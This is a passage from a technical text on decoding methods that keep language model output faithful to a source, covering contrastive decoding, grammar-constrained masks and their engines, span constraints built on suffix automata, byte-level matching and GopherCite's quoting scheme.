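With α at zero this is ordinary decoding. Suppose that the model remembers, wrongly, that the bridge opened in 1931, and that it has these logits for the two years:

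| Token | With the passage | Without the passage | CAD with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1932 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

The passage has made "1932" much more likely, but still slightly less likely than the other candidate. If these were the only two candidates, ordinary decoding would give "1932" a probability of 45%, and CAD would give it 83%.

The same arithmetic can spoil a correct answer. Suppose the right year is 1932, and without the passage "1932" leads "1931" by 3.0. The passage mentions both years, which reduces the lead to 1.0, but ordinary decoding still writes "1932". CAD amplifies the reduction, making the lead 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 3.0 = −1.0, so the answer becomes "1931".

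CAD raises the score of any token that the passage makes more likely, which can include the first word of a paraphrase, so it does not specifically favor copying either.

CAD has had mixed results in experiments. In tests by Santosh and colleagues, it helped with short answers about contracts. With Mistral 7B, it raised the faithfulness score on those questions from 76.3 to 79.6 but lowered coherence from 62.9 to 60.0. On three of the four other legal data sets, which call for longer answers, it lowered both correctness and faithfulness.

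Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, tested CAD on multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document. They ran two small models on 500 questions from each data set, in two settings. In one, the model received a single paragraph that a search engine had found for the question. In the other, the model worked as an agent, alternating between reasoning and its own searches. The table gives F1 without and with CAD.

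| Model and setting | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, one search | 27.0 → 21.7 | 21.0 → 12.2 | 9.5 → 8.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, one search | 39.5 → 37.8 | 35.7 → 29.7 | 15.0 → 13.4 |
| Qwen2 7B, agent | 19.5 → 28.5 | 43.1 → 51.8 | 10.3 → 11.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, agent | 34.7 → 27.0 | 54.6 → 51.4 | 11.7 → 11.2 |

CAD lowered the score in all six cases with a single search, probably because the paragraph seldom contained the answer. It did for 28% of the questions in HotpotQA, 19% in 2WikiMultihopQA and 8% in MuSiQue. Amplifying the influence of a passage that lacks the answer only makes the model rely less on whatever it knows.

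CAD improved Qwen2's results when the model worked as an agent, but some of the improvement had little to do with faithfulness. On HotpotQA, CAD raised the share of questions on which the model completed its reasoning in the required format from 47.9% to 74.5%. A decoder that contrasts the network's later layers with its earlier ones, and makes no separate use of the passage, raised F1 on HotpotQA even more than CAD did, to 32.6.

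### Results from 2026

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured the trade-off in CAD by giving six models with up to 14 billion parameters the same questions with true and altered passages. CAD raised the average score by 7.8 points on altered passages, which contradict what the models have memorized, but lowered it by 2.1 points on true passages. Doubling CAD's strength increased the loss on true passages to 7.7 points.

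They traced part of the problem to the way CAD removes the passage. This also changes the instruction to use it, so CAD amplifies the effects of both. They measured each effect separately, by swapping in an unrelated passage or telling the model to ignore the passage. Swapping the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's answer about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. But the instruction's effect was more concentrated in the cases that needed help, where the passage disagreed with the model's memory. It shrank by 59% when the two agreed, while the passage's effect shrank by 31%.

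Their own method therefore uses two contrasts with separate strengths:

s(v) = ℓ(v) + γ_D · (ℓ(v) − ℓ_D(v)) + γ_E · (ℓ(v) − ℓ_E(v))

Here ℓ is the log-probability under the normal prompt, ℓ_D under the reversed instruction and ℓ_E under the unrelated passage. With γ_D = 1 and γ_E = 0.5, the method gained 7.2 points on altered passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. It turned 3.7% of correct answers on ordinary passages into errors, compared with 7.1% for CAD.

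CAD can also be less effective than a well-worded instruction. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, collected cases in which three models ignored a passage that contradicted them. On passages written for the purpose, CAD got the models to follow the passage in 5% to 19% of these cases, compared with 40% to 66% for the worst of ten instructions and 69% to 99% for the best. On altered web text, CADworked in 28% to 37% of cases, which was better than the worst instruction (no more than 17%) but worse than the best (39% to 74%). The researchers chose both the best instruction and the strength of CAD after seeing the scores, so neither method had that advantage over the other.

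A simpler method adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every token that occurs in the source. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, along with two versions that vary the bonus. In the bridge example, a bonus of 1 raises the probability of "1932" from 0.33 to 0.46 and cuts that of "It" from 0.44 to 0.23. As the bonus grows, the probability of "It" approaches zero. An infinite bonus would mask every token that isn't in the source, but it would ignore word order and so still allow "May 1932". The bonus also leaves the ratio between the probabilities of "1932" and "1931" unchanged, since both years occur in the passage.

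On short news summaries, where most of the right words are in the source, the fixed bonus beat CAD on factual consistency by 15 to 27 points with all three models. When a passage agreed with the model's memory, Mistral 7B answered 56.6% of questions correctly with the bonus and 48.2% with CAD. When the passage contradicted its memory, it answered 36.1% correctly with the bonus and 50.1% with CAD.

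All these methods adjust every answer, including ones that were already fine. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model answer normally, then checks whether the answer occurs in the passage as an unbroken run of words, ignoring capitals, most punctuation and articles. If it does, the method keeps it. If not, the model tries again with CAD, and then with a decoder that contrasts the normal instruction with one to ignore the passage. A further rule rejects retries that repeat the model's answer from memory when the passage favors a different answer.

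This raised scores by 12.5 points on altered passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, for about 1.7 times the computation. Of 24,639 initially correct answers on ordinary passages, it made only four wrong. The check seems to matter more than the choice of decoder. Replacing the contrastive retries with ordinary sampling under a stricter prompt lowered the average score by at least 3 points, but it still beat every method without the check. The scores for plain sampling and CAD come from the same runs as those in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, so the two papers are not independent evidence about CAD.

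The check would accept either "May 1931" or "1932", since both occur in the bridge passage. If neither retry passes, the procedure still returns an answer whose words are not in the passage.

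## Decoders that enforce a format, and what they leave free

Developers mostly use token masks to enforce a format, such as JSON, a notation for data made up of named fields and their values. They can describe the format with a regular expression, which is a pattern for a string, such as "four digits". They can also use a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to one another and to themselves and so can describe nesting, such as lists inside lists. A third option is a JSON schema, which names the fields and the type of value in each. Software translates the schema into a regular expression or a grammar.

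Suppose a developer wants the year the bridge opened, along with a quotation as evidence:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "year":  {"type": "string"},
    "quote": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["year", "quote"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Software first compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. For nested formats it needs a pushdown automaton, which also keeps a stack recording which rules are still unfinished. Generation then repeats three steps:

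1. The parser uses the automaton's current state to find every token that could still lead to a valid string.
2. Software masks all the others, and the model generates a token.
3. The parser reads that token and updates the state.

If the order of the fields and the spacing are fixed, the output develops like this:

| Output so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | an opening brace |
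| `{` | the field name `"year"` |
| `{"year": "19` | almost anything |
| `{"year": "1932"` | a comma |
| `{"year": "1932", "quote": "The bridge` | almost anything |
| `{"year": "1932", "quote": "The bridge opened in 1932."}` | the end token |

The mask controls the braces, commas and field names, but it has almost no effect inside a string. In the example grammar that Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, use for their engine, a string is any run of characters other than a quotation mark or a backslash. The following output therefore satisfies the schema perfectly, although its quotation is invented:

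`{"year": "1931", "quote": "The bridge opened in May 1931."}`

Renaming the field "verbatim_quote" might encourage the model to copy, but it would not change the mask inside the string. To enforce a format without limiting the answer, *Constrained Decoding* declared the answer a string.

The format guarantee is still useful. In tests by Dong and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B wrote valid function calls, which are requests to other software, 62% of the time without a mask and 100% with one. Its failures included extra explanations around the JSON and values of the wrong type.

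### How engines make masks fast

A simple parser checks the whole vocabulary at each step, and Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Dong and colleagues found that this check took 66 milliseconds per generated token, roughly ten times as long as the model itself takes.

The XGrammar engine avoids checking most tokens during generation by working out in advance whether they are valid and storing the results. Inside a JSON string, for example, the token "bridge" is valid wherever that string occurs in the document. A token that contains both a quotation mark and a closing brace is valid only if the string is the last field, so XGrammar has to check it against the stack during generation. With a JSON grammar, only 1,134 tokens need this check, and XGrammar reduces the number to 120 by working out beforehand what can follow a string anywhere in the grammar.

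These and other optimizations cut the time per mask to 0.018 milliseconds. The CPU also computes the mask while the GPU runs the model. For a single request with a JSON schema, generation slowed only from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds per token.

Outlines, an earlier engine, popularized compiling schemas into finite-state machines, which have no stack. Dong and colleagues, who developed XGrammar, measured 44.2 milliseconds per token with Outlines and 6.8 with XGrammar, using the same model and serving software. Both engines have changed since.

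A third engine, llguidance, does little work in advance. It uses an Earley parser, which tracks every way the grammar could account for the text so far, and it builds parts of the automaton only when generation reaches them. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, timed llguidance and XGrammar on a list of 1,000 allowed strings. llguidance took 3 milliseconds to prepare and 85 microseconds for each mask, while XGrammar took 75 milliseconds and 5.8 microseconds. Quick preparation matters when the rule changes with every request, as it would if it came from a document the user had just supplied.

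*XGrammar-2*, a newer engine, also targets this case by reusing the parts that different grammars share. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that it compiles formats more than six times faster than earlier engines.

### Lists of allowed values

A schema can restrict content by listing the permitted values. If the year field allows only "1931" and "1932", the model cannot write "1930" there. Developers use such lists for product categories, medical codes and the names of tools a model may call.

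Long lists are slow to compile, and commercial services limit them. Xu and Bouyarmane cite a maximum of 1,000 values for OpenAI and failures at around 120 for Google's Gemini. Their method stores the list as a trie, a tree in which strings that start the same way share a branch. For example, "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records" share the branch for "medical". Software works out beforehand which tokens can follow each point in the tree. After "medical", these might be "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec".

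The trie compares characters, so it accepts a value however the model divides it into tokens. This avoids the problem with "1912", which can be one token or two. It produces the same masks as a conventional automaton would, but takes only 0.65 microseconds per mask with 1,000 values.

Xu and Bouyarmane tested how the mask affects accuracy in 24 combinations of six models and four data sets. The models had to assign short texts to one of 42 to 150 categories, either immediately or after some free reasoning. With the mask, every answer was a valid category. Without it, at least 95% of answers were valid in only 8 of the 24 combinations. A masked run had the best accuracy in 21 of the 24.

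Weak models gained most from the mask. When Qwen3-1.7B sorted banking questions without it, only 6.6% of its immediate answers were valid categories and 4.8% were correct. With the mask, every answer was a valid category, but only 24.8% were correct.

The count of 21 slightly overstates the mask's benefit because it uses the better result from answering immediately or after reasoning. On CLINC150, the data set with the most categories, the mask cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's immediate answers from 72.4% to 63.0%. This still counted as a win for the mask because masked answers after reasoning reached 73.8%. The three outright exceptions were Gemma 3 12B on two data sets and gpt-oss-20b on one, with losses of up to 5 points.

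The scoring may be part of the reason. Software matched unmasked answers to similar category names, so a slightly misworded answer could still count. A mask, however, can commit the model to the wrong category within its first few tokens.

A mask that permitted only the 74,719 codes in the American classification of diagnoses ensured that every answer was a real code, but accuracy was 0%.

### Grammars built from the input

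A fixed list can't keep a model to a document that its developers have never seen. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, proposed input-dependent grammars, which software writes afresh for each input. They gave grammars for 14 language tasks, and 13 of these depend on the input. One is for extractive summarization, where a summary consists of sentences from the source:

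S → ε | [α] S

Here ε is the empty string and α is any sentence in the input. The rule refers to itself, so it can add one sentence after another. For the bridge passage, α is either "The bridge opened in 1932." or "In May 1931 its deck was joined." A model under this grammar can output either sentence, both in any order, the same one repeatedly, or nothing. It has to copy each sentence whole, so it can't change a word or answer with just "1932".

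Their grammar for question answering has no such restriction. It repeats the question and then allows any sequence of words as the answer.

Geng and colleagues did not test the summarization grammar, but their other experiments show how much it helps to tailor a grammar to the input. In one, the model had to decide which entry in a knowledge base a name referred to. Averaged over six data sets, LLaMA-33B was right 54.1% of the time without a mask. A grammar that allowed any of the knowledge base's roughly 470,000 entries raised this to 68.2%, and one that allowed only the candidates for that particular name raised it to 80.3%. The data sets supplied those candidates, so the model started with a good shortlist. The last grammar also made the model repeat the text leading up to the name, which may have helped.

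In another experiment, LLaMA-33B had to write the grammatical structure of a sentence as a tree. Without a mask, 64.2% of its trees were valid. A fixed grammar raised the share to 72.3%, and a grammar containing the words of the sentence raised it to 100%. But the trees were often wrong. They scored 54.6 on F1, compared with more than 95 for the best specialized parsers, which also had to handle longer sentences.

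The researchers also found that beam search, which develops several candidate outputs at once and returns the one with the highest score, always returned an empty output on two of their three tasks. An empty output needs only the end token, whose probability can be higher than the product of the many probabilities in a full answer. Penalizing short outputs solved the problem on the task where they tried it. The summarization grammar also permits an empty output, so it could have the same problem.

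Sometimes the permitted values change while the model is writing. In a program, for example, later lines can use the name of each new variable. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) build pieces of the grammar during generation, from the names that exist at that point. A typical fixed grammar for SQL, a language for querying databases, only requires a column name to look like a name. In one test where the model could write any such name, all 90 queries referred to columns that did not exist.

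The new method raised the share of SQL queries that returned the right result from 76% to 100%. It generated 11% to 18% less text per second than XGrammar. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no finite collection of grammars with fixed lists of names can exclude every nonexistent name without sometimes blocking a valid one.

A span constraint is also an input-dependent rule, but it permits every stretch of the passage instead of only whole sentences.

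### Does enforcing a format make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON and XML. Classification sometimes improved, which the paper attributes to having fewer answers to choose from. One of the largest losses was on puzzles that ask for the last letters of four names joined together. Llama 3 8B solved about 70% of them in free text and fewer than 10% in JSON.

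In November 2024, Kurt disputed this in *Say What You Mean*, written on behalf of .txt, the company behind Outlines. The study had used different prompts for the two conditions. The JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming it, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. The study's "JSON mode" was also not a strict mask. Kurt gave Llama 3 8B a proper JSON prompt and ran it with and without a mask. The mask raised accuracy from 73% to 77% on the letter puzzle, from 77% to 78% on school mathematics, and from 41% to 44% on an object-tracking task.

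The company has an interest in the result, and the gains are small. The 4-point gain on the letter puzzles amounts to six puzzles out of 150. The rerun still shows that masking can't explain a fall to below 10%. Kurt also found that the scoring method made a large difference. One set of recorded free-text answers from the original study scored 35% when software looked for a single exact phrasing, 57% when a second model extracted the answers, and 61% when software used a few looser patterns.

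Studies from 2026 mostly support Kurt's view of the mask, but also find that asking for a format can make answers worse. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects by giving models the same format instructions with and without a mask. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on mathematics, science and logic in four formats. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect appeared even without the mask. On average, the instructions lowered scores by 3.9 points and the mask lowered them by another 1.6.

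Letting the model reason freely before it formatted the answer recovered most of the loss. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing from the instructions. But enforcing formats other than JSON badly hurt GPT-5.4 nano. Its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when it had to write XML under a mask, compared with 3 points when the prompt only asked for XML.

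Format may matter less than these averages suggest. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

*Constrained Decoding*, from October 2026, offers a proof that a mask cannot hurt under certain conditions. Let y be the correct answer and Zₜ the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, as the model writes y. The mask divides the probability of each token in y by the corresponding Z, so

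P_masked(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

No Z can exceed 1, so if the mask allows the correct answer, the probability of that answer rises or stays the same. In the bridge example, Z₁ was 0.56, so the mask raised the probability of "1932" from 0.33 to 0.59.

The proof treats any reasoning before the answer as fixed and only one exact string as correct. The second condition matters for quotation. Suppose "It" always leads to "It opened in 1932", and a reader would accept either that or "1932". The model gives an acceptable answer 77% of the time without the mask but only 59% of the time with it, because the mask also removes an acceptable answer.

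*Constrained Decoding* also reports that, across eleven open models, masked decoding matched or beat unmasked decoding when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. Enforcing the format alone helped little if the model already followed it. Rules that also limited the answer, for instance to exactly four letters, helped more consistently, by up to 17.4 points. But reasoning inside JSON often lowered accuracy, even with a mask. Qwen3-4B solved 42% of the letter puzzles that way, and 61% when it reasoned freely and then wrote its answer in JSON. Qwen3-8B did better reasoning inside JSON, solving 78% compared with 74%.

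A mask does more damage when it forbids valid answers that the model would naturally write. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested a mask for TypeScript that does not support every feature of the language. For example, it rejects calls to functions defined later in the program. At the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of problems in a standard benchmark without the mask and 72.3% with it.

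In one case, a model would normally have called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it later. After it wrote "is", the mask blocked that name, so the model instead called `isNaN`, an existing function that checks whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave the wrong results. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

Biagiola and colleagues then tried masks for TOML, a simple format for configuration files. A mask that allowed all valid TOML raised Gemma-2-2B's exact match from 31.3% to 48.1% and left an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model at 62.5%. They then forbade the optional space before each equals sign. The large model could still have expressed every correct answer, but its score fell to 1.9%, mostly because it failed to finish in time. Qwen-2.5-32B's score hardly changed, so the damage depends on the model as well as the rule.

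A mask for verbatim quotation must also enforce the source's spacing, punctuation and typing errors, including those a model would normally correct.

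## Restricting output to spans of the input

The simplest mask that software can build from a document allows only the tokens that occur in it. The model can still combine those tokens into sentences that the document does not contain. Every word of "The deck opened in 1931" occurs in the bridge passage, so the mask allows that sentence, even though it is false and does not appear in the passage.

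The passage has 14 tokens, 13 of them distinct, if each word and each full stop counts as one. A mask that only limits the output to these tokens therefore allows 13⁵, or 371,293, five-token outputs, of which only ten are spans of the passage.

With a real vocabulary the rule is weaker still, because many tokens are pieces of words. If a tokenizer splits "1932" into "19" and "32", and "1931" into "19" and "31", the model can also write "1919", which the passage never mentions. A document of several pages probably contains enough pieces to spell almost any word.

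A span constraint takes account of order as well, so it allows a token only where that token continues a stretch of the document.

### Keeping track of every match

To apply a span constraint, software keeps a list of all the places in the context where the output so far could end. Let the tokens of the context be x₁ … xₙ, and let Eₜ be the set of these end positions after the model has written t tokens. At the start, E₀ contains every position from 0 to n, since the output can begin anywhere. Each step then goes as follows:

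1. The software allows the tokens that come directly after a position in the set, A = { xⱼ₊₁ : j is in Eₜ and j < n }, and also the end token.
2. The model picks a token y.
3. If y is not the end token, the software moves the matches forward and drops those that y does not fit: Eₜ₊₁ = { j + 1 : j is in Eₜ and xⱼ₊₁ = y }.

In the bridge passage, "The" is at position 1, "1932" at 5, "In" at 7, "May" at 8 and "joined" at 13. The two full stops are at 6 and 14.

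| Output so far | Where it can end | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | anywhere | any of the 13 tokens |
| The | 1 | "bridge", or stop |
| The bridge | 2 | "opened", or stop |
| May | 8 | "1931", or stop |
| . | 6 or 14 | "In", or stop |
| joined. | 14 | stop |

"The deck opened in 1931" fails at its second word, because only "bridge" follows "The". "May 1932" fails for the same reason.

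The last two rows show why the software has to remember the whole match. Both outputs end in a full stop, so a rule based only on the most recent token would allow "In" after either. The model could then write "joined. In May 1931", which is not in the passage.

The mask always permits the end token, because any part of a span is itself a span, so the model is never left without a permitted token. After a few words, the output usually matches only one place in the input, and the model can then only continue copying from there or stop.

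### Suffix trees and suffix automata

For a short passage, software can simply check every position. This takes more work in a long document, especially at the first step and after common words such as "the", which may appear in hundreds of places.

Listing all the spans in advance is worse, because a text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 of them. That is 105 for the bridge passage and about 50 million for a document of 10,000 tokens. A developer whose provider enforces only JSON schemas could enter the spans as a list of allowed values, but a passage of 45 tokens would exceed a limit of 1,000 values, such as OpenAI's.

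Computer scientists have more compact ways to store the same information. They start from suffixes, the stretches that run to the end of the text, such as "deck was joined." Every span is the beginning of some suffix, so a structure that holds all the suffixes also holds all the spans. The most direct choice is a trie like the one that Xu and Bouyarmane used for lists of values. For the bridge passage it needs a root and 104 other nodes, one for each distinct span. (There are 104 rather than 105 because the full stop occurs twice.)

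A suffix tree is a trie in which every run of nodes without a branch becomes a single edge. After "bridge", for example, the passage continues in only one way, so one edge holds everything from "bridge" to the end. This leaves 16 nodes: the root, one leaf for each of the 14 suffixes, and a branch point after the full stop, where the text either ends or continues with "In".

A suffix automaton saves space differently, by giving two strings the same state if they end at exactly the same positions. "Deck", "its deck" and "1931 its deck" all end only at position 11, and only "was" can follow any of them, so they share a state. The bridge passage again needs 16 states. *Suffix Automaton*, from the documentation for the dsa-templates code library, gives the maximum as 2n − 1 states for a text of length n. For 10,000 tokens, the maximum is 19,999 states, compared with 50 million spans.

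The number of states stays this low because of how spans overlap. If two spans end at the same place, the shorter one is the tail of the longer one, so it ends everywhere the longer one does. The sets of positions where any two spans end are therefore either nested or disjoint. Over n positions, there can be at most n sets with a single position and n − 1 larger sets.

The automaton suits a token mask because it advances one token at a time, whereas a suffix tree needs extra bookkeeping when the output ends partway along an edge. With the automaton, software looks up the current state and allows the tokens that lead out of it. Xu and Bouyarmane point out that the allowed set depends only on the state, not on how the output reached it, so software can store a mask and reuse it.

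The same structure can count how many times a string occurs in the text. A coding assistant could use this count to check that a copied passage occurs only once in a file before editing it.

Suffix automata can also speed up generation without restricting the output. *SAM Decoding* (2024) builds one automaton from the prompt and another from a larger collection of text. When recent output matches text in either, the software proposes the words that followed that text as a draft. The model checks several drafted tokens at once and keeps only those consistent with its own predictions. Combined with another drafting method, this made generation up to 2.49 times as fast as writing one token at a time. The speedup shows that software can build and search these automata quickly enough to keep up with a model. The method doesn't make quotations more accurate, because the model can still reject drafted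 tokens.

### Span rules in existing software

The engine llguidance has a span constraint built in. A developer can apply it to the bridge passage with a two-line grammar:

```
start: QUOTE
QUOTE: %regex { "substring_words": "The bridge opened in 1932. In May 1931 its deck was joined." }
```

The published source code of llguidance describes the rule as accepting any "(possibly empty) contiguous sequence" of chunks. There are three versions, which differ in what counts as a chunk:

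| Option | Chunks | Number in the bridge passage | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `substring_chunks` | pieces chosen by the developer, such as sentences | 2 | either sentence, or both in order | "1932" |
| `substring_words` | words, spaces and punctuation marks | 25 | "1932" | "ridge opened" |
| `substring_chars` | single characters | 59 | "ridge opened" | "May 1932" |

The choice of unit determines where a quotation may start and end. Characters allow the most freedom, including quotations that begin or end in the middle of a word. Words are probably the best choice for most short answers. Whole sentences prevent the model from cutting off a qualification at the end of a sentence, but they rule out a short answer such as "1932".

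The engine joins chunks without adding anything between them, so a developer who splits a document into sentences has to keep the space between two sentences, either as part of one of them or as a separate chunk. The word option handles this automatically. In an example from llguidance's syntax guide, it splits "foo bar. baz" into six chunks, two of which are spaces and one a full stop. A quotation can therefore end just before a full stop, but it can also begin with a space.

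All three versions accept the empty string, so if the span is the whole output, the model can write the end token immediately. Some developers may want this as a way for the model to decline to answer. But it may also cause a model that would have started with a paraphrase to return nothing, because the mask has removed its most probable first word and the end token is the most probable of what remains. A developer can prevent empty quotations by using llguidance to intersect the rule's regular expression with one that requires at least one character.

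By contrast, the substring extractor in Formatron, another engine, excludes the empty string unless the developer asks for it. The extractor stores a suffix automaton of the supplied text.

Not every engine includes such a rule. XGrammar's *Lark Grammar* describes a grammar notation compatible with llguidance's but lists no substring rule. A developer could write one by hand, with a separate rule for each position in the passage. The rule for position 5 would produce "1932" and then either stop or continue to the rule for position 6. The output could begin with any of the 14 rules. The grammar's size would grow only in proportion to the document's length, but parsing with it may be slow. According to the llguidance guide, a similar pattern, in which a rule refers to itself at its right-hand end, reaches the parser's limits after 100 to 1,000 repetitions.

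Built-in rules have limits too. Version 0.6.26 of llguidance stops by default if its automaton exceeds 50,000 states. The library creates states only as generation reaches them, so a long document may not hit the limit, but developers who work with whole books should test for it.

### One string, several token sequences

The bridge example so far treats each word as one token. With a real tokenizer, "1932" could be one token, or "19" and "32", or "1" and "932". If every substring of "1932" is in the vocabulary, there are eight ways to tokenize it.

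A tokenizer normally produces one of these, its canonical tokenization, but a leading space can change the result, as with "1912". The bridge passage has a space before "1932", but if the prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, the model is more likely to start with the token that has no space, which a span constraint that compares tokens forbids. Capital letters also change the tokens. In an example from *llg go brrr*, llguidance's account of how its engine works, Llama's tokenizer splits "ULTIMATE" into three tokens.

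The 2022 study by Sun and colleagues found such mismatches beyond SQuAD. Across eight question-answering data sets, they affected 68.2% to 99.6% of answers with BART's tokenizer and 0.0% to 72.8% with T5's. Handling the leading space correctly removed some mismatches, but they remained common.

The researchers then tested whether the mismatches affected training by fine-tuning two versions of BART on the same questions. They trained one on answers tokenized separately from the passages, as usual, and the other on answer tokens taken directly from the tokenized passages. The table gives F1 for each version in that order.

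| Training data | Same data set | Average of seven other data sets |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.5 → 88.5 | 47.8 → 49.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.5 → 76.6 | 44.5 → 47.8 |
| NewsQA | 65.0 → 65.6 | 54.9 → 55.7 |

The models trained on the passage's tokens also learned faster and gave fewer answers that did not occur in the passage. The gains were modest, and scores fell slightly in three of the 21 comparisons on other data sets. Sun and colleagues suggest that the usual method makes the task harder because the model must learn to convert one token sequence into another as well as find the answer.

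Neither version of BART used a mask, so a mismatch only made the right answer somewhat harder to learn. Under a span constraint on tokens, a mismatch rules out the usual token sequence for the right answer. The model can still produce the same text using the passage's tokens, but it may assign them much lower probability and output a different span.

A similar problem occurs at the end of a prompt. Ribeiro explains in *The Art of Prompt Design* that the boundary between prompt and output can split text where the tokenizer normally would not. If a prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, the model can no longer write the usual token for a space followed by "1932", because the space is already there. Guidance, the library from which llguidance developed, handles this with token healing. It removes the last token of the prompt and uses a mask to require that the model's next token begin with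 the removed characters. The model can then write the space and the year as one token.

Spacing can also change when software converts tokens back into text. The widely used Hugging Face Transformers library has an option that deletes spaces before punctuation. With that option on, the model may copy every token of "1932 ." correctly and the user will still see "1932." Some tokenizers, including T5's, also change spacing when they convert text into tokens, because they reduce several spaces in a row to one. A span constraint built from those tokens would enforce a slightly altered version of the document.

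### Matching bytes instead of tokens

The usual remedy is to compare bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. In the standard encoding, UTF-8, unaccented English letters, digits, spaces and basic punctuation take one byte each, and most other characters take two to four. Each ordinary token stands for a fixed string of bytes, so software can check whether adding that string to the output would still give a span of the document, regardless of how the document was divided into tokens.

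To do this quickly, llguidance arranges the whole vocabulary in a trie, with one byte per step. It moves through the trie and the rule together. Suppose the model has written "The bridge opened in", so the source continues with a space and "1932." The software follows the branch for the space, then "1", then "9", and so on, and allows every complete token that it passes. These might be:

- a space on its own
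- a space and "1"
- a space and "19"
- a space and "1932"

A token made of a space and "a" fails at its second byte, so the software skips every longer token that starts with those two bytes, such as a space followed by "about".

If the model picks the space and "19", the next mask allows "3" and "32". Every tokenization produces the same characters, so the software accepts any of them. As long as the source continues, at least one token fits, because the vocabulary includes a token for every byte value.

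Skipping whole branches makes masks with few allowed tokens fast to compute. A span constraint is therefore slowest at the start of a quotation, when any part of the document could match, and becomes very fast once a few characters have narrowed down the matches.

Two other methods give the same result. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) combines the rule for characters with a description of the vocabulary in advance, producing an automaton that works directly on tokens. This avoids searching the trie during generation, but the preparation is harder to justify when a user supplies a document for a single question. Software can also avoid computing a full mask by letting the model draw a token, checking its bytes, and drawing again if the token does not fit. If the software removes rejected tokens from later draws, the probabilities are the same as with a mask.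 When the model is already copying well, the first draw usually fits, but in the worst case the software has to test the whole vocabulary.

A span of bytes can start or end in the middle of a character. The Polish word "żółw" has four characters but seven bytes, and a quotation that started at the second byte would begin with a broken character. The llguidance engine avoids this by allowing only valid UTF-8 unless the developer turns that check off.

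Byte matching also lets the model use token sequences that it rarely saw in training. Suppose the source misspells "bridge" as "brigde". The mask forbids the token for "bridge" but allows "bri", so the model may start the correct word with "bri" and then have to continue with "gde". The copy is exact, but the unusual token sequence may make the model's later predictions less reliable.

When a rule leaves only one possible continuation, the engine can insert the text itself, using the canonical tokenization, which is the one the model's tokenizer would produce. llguidance does this, and according to its source code, leaving the choice of tokens to the model generally reduces both quality and speed. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) also uses the canonical tokenization for forced text. Its engine inserts this text without running the model,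 so masked output needs fewer model runs than unconstrained output.

An ordinary span constraint benefits little from this because the model may stop at any point, so the next word is never forced. A constraint to whole sentences benefits much more, because the engine can fill in the rest of a sentence once the model has written enough to identify it.

Even with byte matching, a span constraint requires the output to match the passage exactly, including capitalization. If a model answers the question about the bridge with "In 1932", the year is right, but the mask blocks the answer because the passage has "in 1932". The mask allows "In" as the first word because the second sentence starts with it, but the next word can then only be "May".

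## Switching between free text and enforced quotation

A span constraint on the whole output prevents the model from explaining anything in its own words. Software can instead apply the constraint only to quotations. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, such as a square bracket. It must then copy from the source until it produces a closing marker, after which it writes freely again.

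With the bridge passage as the source, an answer could develop like this:

| Output so far | Mode | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| The crossing opened in | free | any token, including "[" |
| The crossing opened in [ | quoting | any of the 13 tokens in the passage, or "]" |
| The crossing opened in [1932 | quoting | the full stop, or "]" |
| The crossing opened in [1932] | free | any token, including the end token |

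The guarantee covers only the text between the brackets. The model could also write "The crossing opened in May [1932]", which is false although the quotation is exact.

### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, used this design in GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind. They built it on Gopher, a decoder-only model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite finds web pages through Google Search, then writes a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. For the bridge passage, its output might be:

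`%<In 1932.>%(History of the bridge)%[The bridge opened in 1932.]%`

Software follows the markers through seven states:

| State | Marker that leads to it | What the model may write |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | anything |
| Within the claim | `%<` | anything |
| Claim ended | `>%` | only the start of a title |
| Within the title | `%(` | the exact title of one of the pages |
| Title ended | `)%` | only the start of a quotation |
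| Within the quotation | `%[` | text that begins, continues or ends a quotation from the pages |
| Quotation ended | `]%` | anything, including a new claim |

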